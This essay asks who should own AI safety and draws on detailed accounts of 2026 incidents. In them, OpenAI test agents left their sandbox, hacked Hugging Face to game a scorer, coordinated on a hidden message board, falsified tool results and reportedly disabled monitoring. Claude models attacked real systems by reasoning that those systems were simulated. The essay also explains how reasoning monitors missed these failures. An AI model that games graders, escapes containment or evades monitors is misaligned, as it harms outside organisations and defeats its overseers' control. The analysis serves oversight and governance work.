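A security engineer could still do much of the work on those rules. He could look for ways a model could score without doing the task, such as tests it can edit or an answer key it can read, which are often permission errors. He could also trace what information reaches the grader, audit random samples, control changes to the environments, and make sure the person who built an environment can't dismiss a warning about it without someone else's agreement. He would need some authority. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* compares an adviser who must win an argument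 over every precaution to a builder who may touch the bricks only with tweezers.

Other jobs need machine-learning research, and here a security engineer's instincts could do harm. Adding a monitor during training and penalising the cheating it catches may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. When Anthropic added a monitor for sandbox escapes to its training environments, it had to modify the design to avoid rewarding evasion. Finding out why a model seeks a grader's approval is also a research problem. OpenAI's definition of "reward-seeking" covers both a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that does so to protect some other aim, and the two might behave identically in every test.

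A reviewer also can't predict from the code what a model will learn from a sound environment. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic had early versions of some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the released model's training, partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and added more environments of this general kind. On a ten-point scale of how badly a model reasons its way past inconvenient rules and evidence, where lower is better, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. A security engineer could have checked those tasks for loopholes but couldn't have known that the model would be worse without them, which Anthropic's own researchers didn't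 know at the time either.

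## What did the incidents of 2026 show?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that its models had got into other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking ability. Security staff and alignment researchers at both companies then had to work out what had happened and how to prevent it from happening again. Their accounts are the best evidence so far on whether either group could have done this alone.

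### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. During the test, OpenAI switches off some of the usual safeguards to see the model's full ability, and relies on a sandbox to keep the model away from real systems. In July, agents taking the test left the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test, and no human directed the attack. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

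The first warning signs appeared during training in May, when agents that should have worked separately started leaving one another messages on a shared internal service. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the message board and moving beyond their sandbox. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

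A week later, the agents' activity knocked out the shared service, and on 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. Responders found signs that an intruder had administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and reported one of them to the supplier. But the leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board or realise that the agents' communication was significant. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had reached the internet again and rebuilt the message board.

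The July response was good vulnerability management. The team found the flaws, fixed them and told the supplier. But it then gave the model access to the repaired service again, although the model had the same tasks and still tended to look for ways around them. Someone who had followed the model's behaviour since May might have asked whether it should be running at all.

### Who stopped the attack?

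The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after another internal alert.

In its first public statement, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is accurate but incomplete, because the alert came three days after Hugging Face, the victim, had gone public. OpenAI also credited Hugging Face's security team and its agents with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems.

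Of the five classes of harm, OpenAI experienced a misaligned action and Hugging Face an attack on the system. Hugging Face's staff successfully responded as they would have to a human intruder, without needing to know why this one was there. OpenAI's security staff could use much the same skills to repair the damage to their own systems, but they had no such simple way to deal with the source, because it was a model that their colleagues were testing.

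During the emergency, Hugging Face's investigators also ran into other companies' safeguards against misuse, which they had no power to change. When they tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models refused, because a filter for malicious content can't distinguish studying an attack from preparing one. The investigators switched to an open-weight model on their own machines, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

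### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI let three outsiders spend six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and they describe the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

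In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They spent the following days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and the attack grew out of that effort. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it.

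The agents had misunderstood the scorer. Some had read in a public description of ExploitGym that a correct answer wouldn't count unless the agent had found it in the intended way, but OpenAI's own version didn't check this. The agents' long attack on another company therefore didn't improve their scores.

A security investigator who studied only the traces at Hugging Face would have seen stolen credentials and copied data, and might reasonably have suspected an ordinary thief. The agents' reasoning suggested that they broke in to satisfy a scorer, so somebody also needed to examine what training had taught the model about scorers. OpenAI did so and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had rewarded some of them.

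Some agents read the message board, recognised that the others were breaking into real systems, and declined to take part. Greenblatt also found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although more than 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that an agent had deliberately falsified. The falsifications he and his colleagues saw were tests that anyone could easily spot.

This investigation can't settle who at OpenAI was at fault. Its agreed scope was the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration over one week in July. It excluded the safeguards, the company's response and its planned remedies, so the account of who knew what in May and June is OpenAI's own. The investigators also had more material than three people could read in six days, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the hack, according to Axios' *AI's agent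 containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They don't think that agent misled them, but they can't be sure. METR has since called for fuller independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder, these would let outsiders search training data for similar incidents and, ideally, remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes.

### OpenAI's plan of action

OpenAI's plan has four parts: security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response.

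The work on security and containment is largely conventional. OpenAI is isolating risky tests more strictly, restricting their network access with several independent controls, and using its own models to look for weaknesses before other agents find them. Cotra told Axios that only securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. She may be right about the long run, but better isolation can be in place within weeks and doesn't require knowing why a model misbehaves.

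OpenAI now requires automatic checks on the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. It already had such monitors in July and used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using behaviour it had found in this incident. People at OpenAI had already seen related behaviour more than six weeks before the break-in.

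The alignment part concerns how models behave when they are stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible, and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had asked it to attack a real company, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board.

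Incident response may matter most to the question of who should own AI safety. OpenAI says this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. It promises clearer rules about which behaviours staff must report, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders from safety, security and research must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

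On 27 June, the run continued because the responders saw no sufficient reason to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need a good reason to let it continue. But the rule applies only if someone has classed the behaviour as severe. A responder who considers agents leaving one another messages a curiosity could still let the run continue. The thresholds for severity therefore matter as much as the deadline, and security staff would need help from alignment researchers to set them. In September, OpenAI also published rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six reports of cases from the previous six months (OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*).

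### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own test records for similar failures, starting on 23 July. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. The earliest dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It dated from January and had gone undetected for about seven months.

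According to Anthropic's later assessment, all four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic says that its internal security played no part in the incidents, and that they wouldn't have happened if the partner's environments had been sealed as intended.

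Anthropic's view of the cause changed over the summer. In July, it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was a simulation. By 31 August, it was describing one failure of operational security and two alignment failures. The alignment failures were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

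It changed its mind partly because of experiments that a normal security investigation wouldn't include. Researchers restarted a model from a point in the middle of an incident, changed the evidence and watched what it did. With Claude Mythos 5, whose actions had reached 15 outside systems, making it clearer that the systems were real made little difference. The model acknowledged that harm was more likely but continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. An internal research model had stopped without prompting when it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

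The logs recorded what each model had done, but investigators couldn't tell from them that Opus 4.7 might respond to a clearer statement of its permissions while Mythos 5 would probably need something more. A security team that believed Mythos 5's explanation might have fixed the configuration and closed the case, much as OpenAI's responders did in early July.

### Why pre-release testing gave no warning

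Anthropic says its audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had seen milder signs, such as Claude Fable 5 finding excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents it found involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, so a small random sample would probably have missed them all. Yet in a simulation that recreated Mythos 5's own incident, that model did severe harm about 80% of the time. The failure was rare overall but common in one situation. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did severe harm in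 the same simulation about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how worrying that is, because these two models acted only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. This is evidence against relying on monitoring alone to contain biased reasoning. A security engineer might give the monitor the network records instead of the model's explanations, which would probably help, but someone would still have to know that the explanations were unreliable.

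### The 150 engineers

Anthropic's security team already had a great deal of authority. In early April, before anyone had found the incidents, it began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

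This is about as much support as a CISO could hope for, and it produced improvements such as blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default. But Anthropic admits that the work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts from those evaluations afterwards. At least one of the incidents, in June, happened after the drive had started. The drive concentrated on Anthropic's own systems, but the open internet connection was at a partner, where the security team wasn't watching, so its extra staff and authority didn't help.

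Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, criticised Anthropic on similar grounds in a letter to its chief executive on 2 September. He called Anthropic's reply to his earlier questions insufficient because the company withheld the logs and didn't fully answer most of the questions. He asked how often Anthropic's internal models had left their authorised environments in the past year, whether anyone at Anthropic or its partner had noticed anything odd before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He concluded that nothing in the reply suggested that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

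Some of this is hard to dispute, because Anthropic started looking only after a competitor's announcement. It has since disclosed the fourth incident, published the Mythos 5 transcript, searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another case as severe, and agreed to an independent METR investigation lasting at least eight weeks. METR's November report on Anthropic is separate and concerns how much AI speeds up the company's own research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes. Casar's question about the logs is the most useful for any organisation that uses outside testers, because each side can easily assume the other is reading the logs.

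### Which discipline does each fix need?

The table sorts the two companies' main fixes by the expertise each fix needs. Neither company sorts them this way, and a few could arguably go in a different group.

| Fix | Company | Discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger sandboxes and tighter limits on network access | Both | Security |
| Regular attempts to break the sandboxes, using the companies' own models | Both | Security |
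| About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, before anyone found the incidents | Anthropic | Security |
| Training models to stop safely when a task is impossible | OpenAI | Alignment research |
| Training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents | OpenAI | Alignment research |
| Repairing or removing training environments that reward cheating | Anthropic | Both |
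| Pre-release tests that recreate the conditions of the incidents | Anthropic | Both |
| Monitoring models' reasoning and actions, with alerts to people who can intervene | Both | Both |
| Checking that an exercise is solvable and telling the model what is out of bounds | Anthropic | Both |
| Rules for reporting misaligned behaviour, pausing a run and approving a restart | OpenAI | Both |

Many fixes need both security expertise and an understanding of how models reason. For example, Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the sandbox has a hole, the first instruction still applies, but the second becomes false and may lead the model to conclude that the internet it has found isn't real. A security engineer can verify that the connection is closed, but the reason for the new wording comes from studying how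 the models reasoned when it was open.

### A failure of security, alignment or communication?

The argument for calling these incidents security failures is that no outside organisation would have suffered if isolation had worked. It is strongest for Anthropic, whose partner left the connection open by mistake. It is weaker for OpenAI, which had tested its sandbox and did not know about the weaknesses that made it fail, nor did anyone else. The argument does not apply to a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there. When a task needs the internet, somebody has to rely partly on the model's judgement.

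Differences between agents and between models are better evidence of an alignment failure than the companies' own statements. Some OpenAI agents joined the attack and others refused, though all faced the same message board. In Anthropic's recreation, newer models did harm less than half as often as Mythos 5. If containment alone explained the incidents, the choice of model would have made little difference. But behaviour also depended on the setting. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. So it would be misleading to treat alignment as a fixed property that researchers can certify before handing a model to a security team.

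The third explanation, that the right people didn't talk to each other, fits OpenAI well. An internal team had seen the message board in late May, and on-call responders had seen it on 27 June, yet the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about it. Telling them would have taken almost no effort compared with retraining a model or rebuilding a research network. But telling them might not have been enough, since the June responders knew about the message board and the movement beyond the sandbox and still let the run continue. They needed someone who could explain what the behaviour might lead to, and a rule to stop the run by default.

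This explanation fits Anthropic less well because, as far as the company has disclosed, nobody there had noticed anything to pass on. Anthropic's problem was that nobody was watching closely enough. A single owner for evaluations might have helped both companies. At OpenAI, that person could have connected the observations from May, June and July, and at Anthropic, they could have insisted that somebody check the partner's environment and read its logs.

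Whether such an owner comes from security or alignment research matters less than whether they can get help from the other field and halt a test. An owner from security who treated each escape as a flaw to patch would have repeated OpenAI's response of early July. An alignment researcher who left the agents running to study the message board would have done no better.

### What California alleges

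On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". Bonta blames the attack on an internal culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability.

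The suit makes two legal claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One is that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly through misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. The other is that its conduct was a public nuisance, because unsafe testing put businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk. Bonta also alleges, citing what OpenAI told his office, that the company lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these are not 80 confirmed attacks. The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. No court has ruled on any of this.

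Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If so, the monitors in OpenAI's plan need protection from the models being monitored, which is a conventional job for a security team.

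OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and points to its published reports and strengthened safeguards. Anthropic's incidents partly support that reply, but they don't explain why OpenAI's agents were still running on 11 July, two weeks after its own responders had traced the activity to the test.

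## Who is responsible for AI safety today?

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to write down who could stop a test and who could approve a restart. Most organisations that use AI bought it and have no training runs to stop, but they still need someone to be responsible if a chatbot or agent does harm. Surveys of who holds that responsibility give very different results.

### Managing AI security and answering for AI

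HackerOne, a security-testing company, surveyed more than 400 CISOs in 13 industries. According to TechTarget's *From security to trust*, 84% of them manage AI security and a third test their AI by attacking it. A reader could easily conclude that CISOs already own AI safety.

In October 2026, IANS, which sells security research and advice, and the recruitment firm Artico Search published a survey of companies. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the CISO has primary accountability for AI governance at 26% of companies with revenue under $1 billion, 11% of those with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion, and 7% of larger ones.

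Both results can be true, because the questions differ. The pharmacy's CISO might be a control owner who checks the supplier's security and decides which patient records the refund agent can reach. She would then tell HackerOne that she manages AI security. But if another executive decides whether the chatbot is accurate enough to put online, she would tell IANS that somebody else is accountable.

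Two CISOs who could have given HackerOne the same answer describe their jobs differently. Aaron Weismann of the American health system Main Line Health told TechTarget, "The risk my team and I own is the risk to information." He asks whether an AI system is making things up, but describes modelling accuracy as the data scientists' main concern and regulation as the lawyers'. Pritesh Parekh of the software company PagerDuty sees his role as broader, and works with product and machine-learning teams to make sure that AI's results meet both safety and security standards.

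"AI governance" also differs slightly from AI safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) treats safety as one part of responsible AI, alongside others such as fairness, privacy and transparency, and cites studies in which training that improved one part consistently made others worse. So a person who governs AI may have to accept a little less safety to improve another part.

### Who has the job when the CISO doesn't?

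At the medium-sized companies in the IANS survey, the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the organisation's computing, is most often accountable (38%). At the largest companies, a chief AI officer or head of AI is most often accountable (22%), followed by the CIO (18%). That lead amounts to about three of the 73 large companies surveyed, so it could be chance. The fall in the CISO's share from 26% to 7% is too large to be chance. A likely reason is that a big company can afford a separate executive for AI, while a small one gives the job to someone it already employs.

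Depending on company size, 15% to 19% of the CISOs said no single executive was accountable (Infosecurity Magazine gives 14% to 19%). Some of those companies may have a committee that shares the responsibility, but it is seldom a board committee. Only 21% of the largest companies and 9% of the others have a fully working board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI, and nearly half don't plan one.

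Companies have been quicker to appoint people to secure AI. Among the largest, 65% have a head of AI security, but most of these people also hold another leadership job, and only 18% of the companies have a dedicated role. Infosecurity Magazine contrasts the 65% with 6% at companies under $1 billion, but the lower figure seems to count only dedicated roles. Hinton reports that another 38% of those smaller companies combine the role with another job, so the real gap is much narrower. Artico recruits executives and benefits when companies create new posts, so the enthusiasm for this one should be treated with some caution.

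All 514 people who answered the AI questions were CISOs. Few of those at large companies claimed the job, which is striking because one might expect CISOs to exaggerate their own importance. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told a security conference the same month that the CISO rarely owns the business risk of deploying AI. He said the CISO should explain that risk to other executives and make sure they understand which of them owns it (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

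### What do other professions think?

ISACA, a professional association that sells AI courses and qualifications, surveyed over 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology (ISACA, 2026). It asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error in their organisation. Of the respondents, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the CIO or chief technology officer, and 13% the CISO. Another 20% didn't know.

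Of these surveys, this one comes closest to addressing who owns AI safety, because it asks about harm whether or not an attacker is involved. But it measures what employees believe, and they may be wrong about their own company. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that a serious incident could reveal that the board had assumed the CISO was responsible.

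Privacy professionals give yet another answer. When their association, IAPP, asked in 2025 which function had primary responsibility for AI governance, privacy and legal teams tied for first with 22% each, and IT had 17%. Security was not in the top five. In more recent IAPP research, 67% of companies said the privacy function was responsible, according to AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*. Companies are unlikely to have reorganised so much so quickly, so most of the increase probably comes from a change in the question or in who answered it.

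A McKinsey and Stanford University survey of nearly 500 respondents, summarised by the bank MUFG (2026), found that technology, information security and compliance departments mostly run AI governance. Security is therefore among the main departments running it, but an executive elsewhere may be accountable for the outcome. The same survey found 17% more AI-specific governance roles than a year earlier, according to IAPP, so some of the work is moving to dedicated staff.

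### Could anyone switch it off?

The ISACA poll also asked how quickly respondents' organisations could halt an AI system because of a security incident. Of the respondents, 56% didn't know, about a third thought it would take an hour or less, and 7% thought it would take longer. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that, in the full results, 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting a system down.

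These figures probably overstate how many companies are helpless, because an auditor may not know how to stop the refund agent even though the engineers who run it do. But an auditor or a privacy officer may well be the first to notice a problem, and would need to know whom to call. Comments ISACA published with the full poll recommend deciding in advance who can halt an AI-enabled process, under what conditions and how fast.

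People often can't intervene in time. Only 36% of respondents said humans approve most AI-generated actions beforehand. Another 26% said humans review selected decisions afterwards, and 11% said humans step in only when something alerts them.

Appointing a chief AI officer doesn't necessarily solve this. IBM, which sells AI systems and advice about them, surveyed 1,667 senior AI leaders in 33 countries, 100 of them in Britain. Only 16% of the British leaders had full authority over AI investment, according to ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance*. IBM also found that the fifth of leaders worldwide who got the best results from AI were almost four times as likely as the rest to be able to adjust or pause a running system without major disruption. That ability may be a cause of their success or just a sign of a well-run company.

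These executives also have reasons not to stop an AI system. In Britain, 77% of the AI leaders said risk, governance and compliance processes slow AI down, and 73% of chief AI officers felt their organisation was in danger of falling behind competitors. An officer worried about falling behind might still switch off a chatbot that gives children adult doses, but probably more slowly than a pharmacist would.

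### OpenAI moves safety into research

At the companies that build models, the chief executive sometimes supervises safety and security personally. Sam Altman did so at OpenAI until March 2026, when he told staff he was giving up direct oversight of both teams. The Information reported that he wanted to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres. According to press reports, the safety teams moved under research, and the security team under the part of the company that builds its infrastructure. Researchers and security engineers would then have reported to different executives, though it is unclear whether this contributed to the missed warnings of May and June.

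In July, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president of research who led the alignment work. She became vice president of research and safety, according to WIRED. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. None of the reports describes security as part of the merger.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a memo that the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which increased the demands on safety. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, critics reply that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay a product.

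Chen's argument is strongest for problems that begin in training, such as a scoring rule that rewards cheating, because a reviewer who first sees the model when it is finished is too late to prevent them. Her critics are most persuasive about the period just before a release, because Glaese is now responsible for research progress as well as safety. If her safety staff wanted to hold back a model her researchers had finished, she would have to rule against part of her own organisation.

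OpenAI has reorganised its safety work so often that any description of it may soon be out of date. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling far more capable future systems. It dissolved its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks, and designed ways to contain them. The team still had a head when Heidecke's departure became public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams.

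OpenAI denied the Financial Times report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web published the denial.

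In both accounts, senior staff divide the work by subject, and Dylan Scandinaro, who ran the team, now works on the implications of AI that improves itself. The remaining dispute is whether people who work this way still form a team. The answer would matter if a model showed several worrying signs at once, none of them alarming alone. On OpenAI's account, Jain could put the evidence together, but the company hasn't said whether she has staff to do so or only receives separate reports.

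Dividing safety work among teams has advantages. Warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, and a specialist in biological risk may learn more by working alongside the people who build the system. But in the summer nobody at OpenAI connected the warnings from different teams, and dividing the work further seems likely to make that problem worse unless someone is assigned to connect them.

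Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. They warned in an open letter that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking up. OpenAI replied on 9 October that the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns, and that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared.

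Shortly after resigning from OpenAI, David Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that he left because of its culture and its unsafe approach to developing AI. The title of Sputnik's *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026) overstates his role. He ran the team responsible for transparency about safety and helped produce the system cards that describe OpenAI's models.

### Who at OpenAI can stop a release?

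The dismissed researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. With so many bodies involved, people can easily lose track of who makes the decisions.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework was fairly clear about who decides whether to release a model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. So The Next Web goes too far in suggesting that the Preparedness team used to own the decision when a model reached a critical threshold. Under those rules, the team could supply evidence for stopping a release but couldn't stop it itself.

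OpenAI says it "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" in August, which included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it intended to release, but it doesn't say who made the decision. A safety official may have insisted on the pause against the researchers' wishes, or everyone may have agreed. Only the first would be evidence that somebody has stop authority in the strict sense.

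### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Anthropic sorts its safety goals under four main headings in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Security means preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. Safeguards are meant to prevent dangerous use by customers and inside the company. Alignment means ensuring that the models don't cause harm of their own accord and follow the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how its model Claude should behave. Policy covers proposals to governments.

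The first three headings correspond closely to attack, misuse and misaligned action. Ordinary wrong answers have no obvious place, although the constitution might cover some. The headings describe kinds of work without naming the executive in charge of each. Anthropic says that many of the goals require coordination across reporting lines, and that it publishes them partly to force itself to coordinate.

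One of Anthropic's goals shows why security staff and alignment researchers need to coordinate. Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". Security staff know how to look for a disloyal employee, but alignment researchers are more likely to know what a model's misbehaviour would look like in the same records.

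Anthropic revised the roadmap on 19 October, adding physical security at data centres to its security goals, which it aims to reach by July 2027. It also retired its alignment goal while it considers which goals would be most effective, so alignment currently has no target date. The old goal included an extra check on samples of training data, which Anthropic dropped from routine use because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a reasonable explanation for dropping the check, but outsiders now have fewer commitments to hold the company to on alignment than on security.

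The roadmap doesn't name anyone who can stop a release. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together, and required them to inform the board before going ahead with a model that might need stronger protections.

Google DeepMind and Microsoft also published rules for their most capable models in 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a corporate governance body to approve a safety case before general release of a model that had reached a critical level of capability. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The framework also mentioned several internal councils that might review the company's response, including one for the safety of very advanced AI. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework gave the decision to the executive officers in charge of its AI governance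 programme or their delegates.

None of these four companies' 2025 rules assigned the release decision to the head of security. The rules also applied mainly to catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. A model that sometimes suggested an adult dose of medicine for a toddler would have been well below their thresholds, so whoever approves ordinary products would have decided whether to release it.

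## What is the case for security ownership?

Frontier developers have research executives, safety teams and advisory groups to argue over a release. The pharmacy has none of these, but it may well have a security team. Most people who argue for putting security in charge of AI safety have organisations like the pharmacy in mind, and many of them sell products or advice to security teams. They make five main arguments.

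### Budgets, on-call staff and the board

IANS Research's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) says the "AI mission belongs to the CISO" because security leaders combine technical depth with expertise in managing risk, though IANS's own later survey found that few large companies had given them the job. There is also a practical argument for doing so. If the refund agent starts paying strangers at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, someone who can suspend its account has to be awake. Many security teams already have people on call, money for monitoring tools and practice at handling emergencies, all of which a new safety department would need time to build.

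CISOs also speak to the board more than they used to. Fastly, which sells web security, found in an earlier survey that 41% of organisations had increased the CISO's role in board-level decisions within a year. In Tanium's *How CISOs can become AI risk advisers*, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, says boards increasingly ask CISOs to distinguish AI security from AI safety. A board that asks the CISO about both may assume that she is in charge of both.

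Many organisations don't have these resources. Only 49% of those surveyed by Deloitte have a CISO role in 2026, up from 31% in 2023. In the 2026 essay *Don't just aim for frontier labs*, cybersecurity professional Emile Delcourt estimates that organisations have roughly 1 to 1.5 security staff per hundred employees, and thinks the results have been poor even for the work those staff already do. At that ratio, a pharmacy chain with 400 employees would have four to six security staff, who would have to take on medical advice as well.

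### Accountability without control

A more serious reply is that a CISO can have a budget and the board's attention but still not control the product. Sapio Research surveyed 2,000 IT decision-makers at large organisations in late 2025 for Fastly's 2026 report, according to Fastly's *AI-First Businesses are Paying an “AI Speed Tax”*. Of the organisations, 73% hold the CISO ultimately accountable when a breach occurs. But only 43% say ownership is clear, and another 43% say it isn't, Infosecurity Magazine reports. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16% hold the CISO accountable and also say ownership is unclear.

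The survey covers breaches, so it is only indirect evidence about AI safety. But security teams know breaches better than any other harm, and if responsibility for those is unclear, responsibility for a chatbot's medical advice is unlikely to be clearer. Fastly also found that half of "AI-first" organisations, which build AI into their main processes from the start, lack clear accountability structures, compared with 23% of other organisations.

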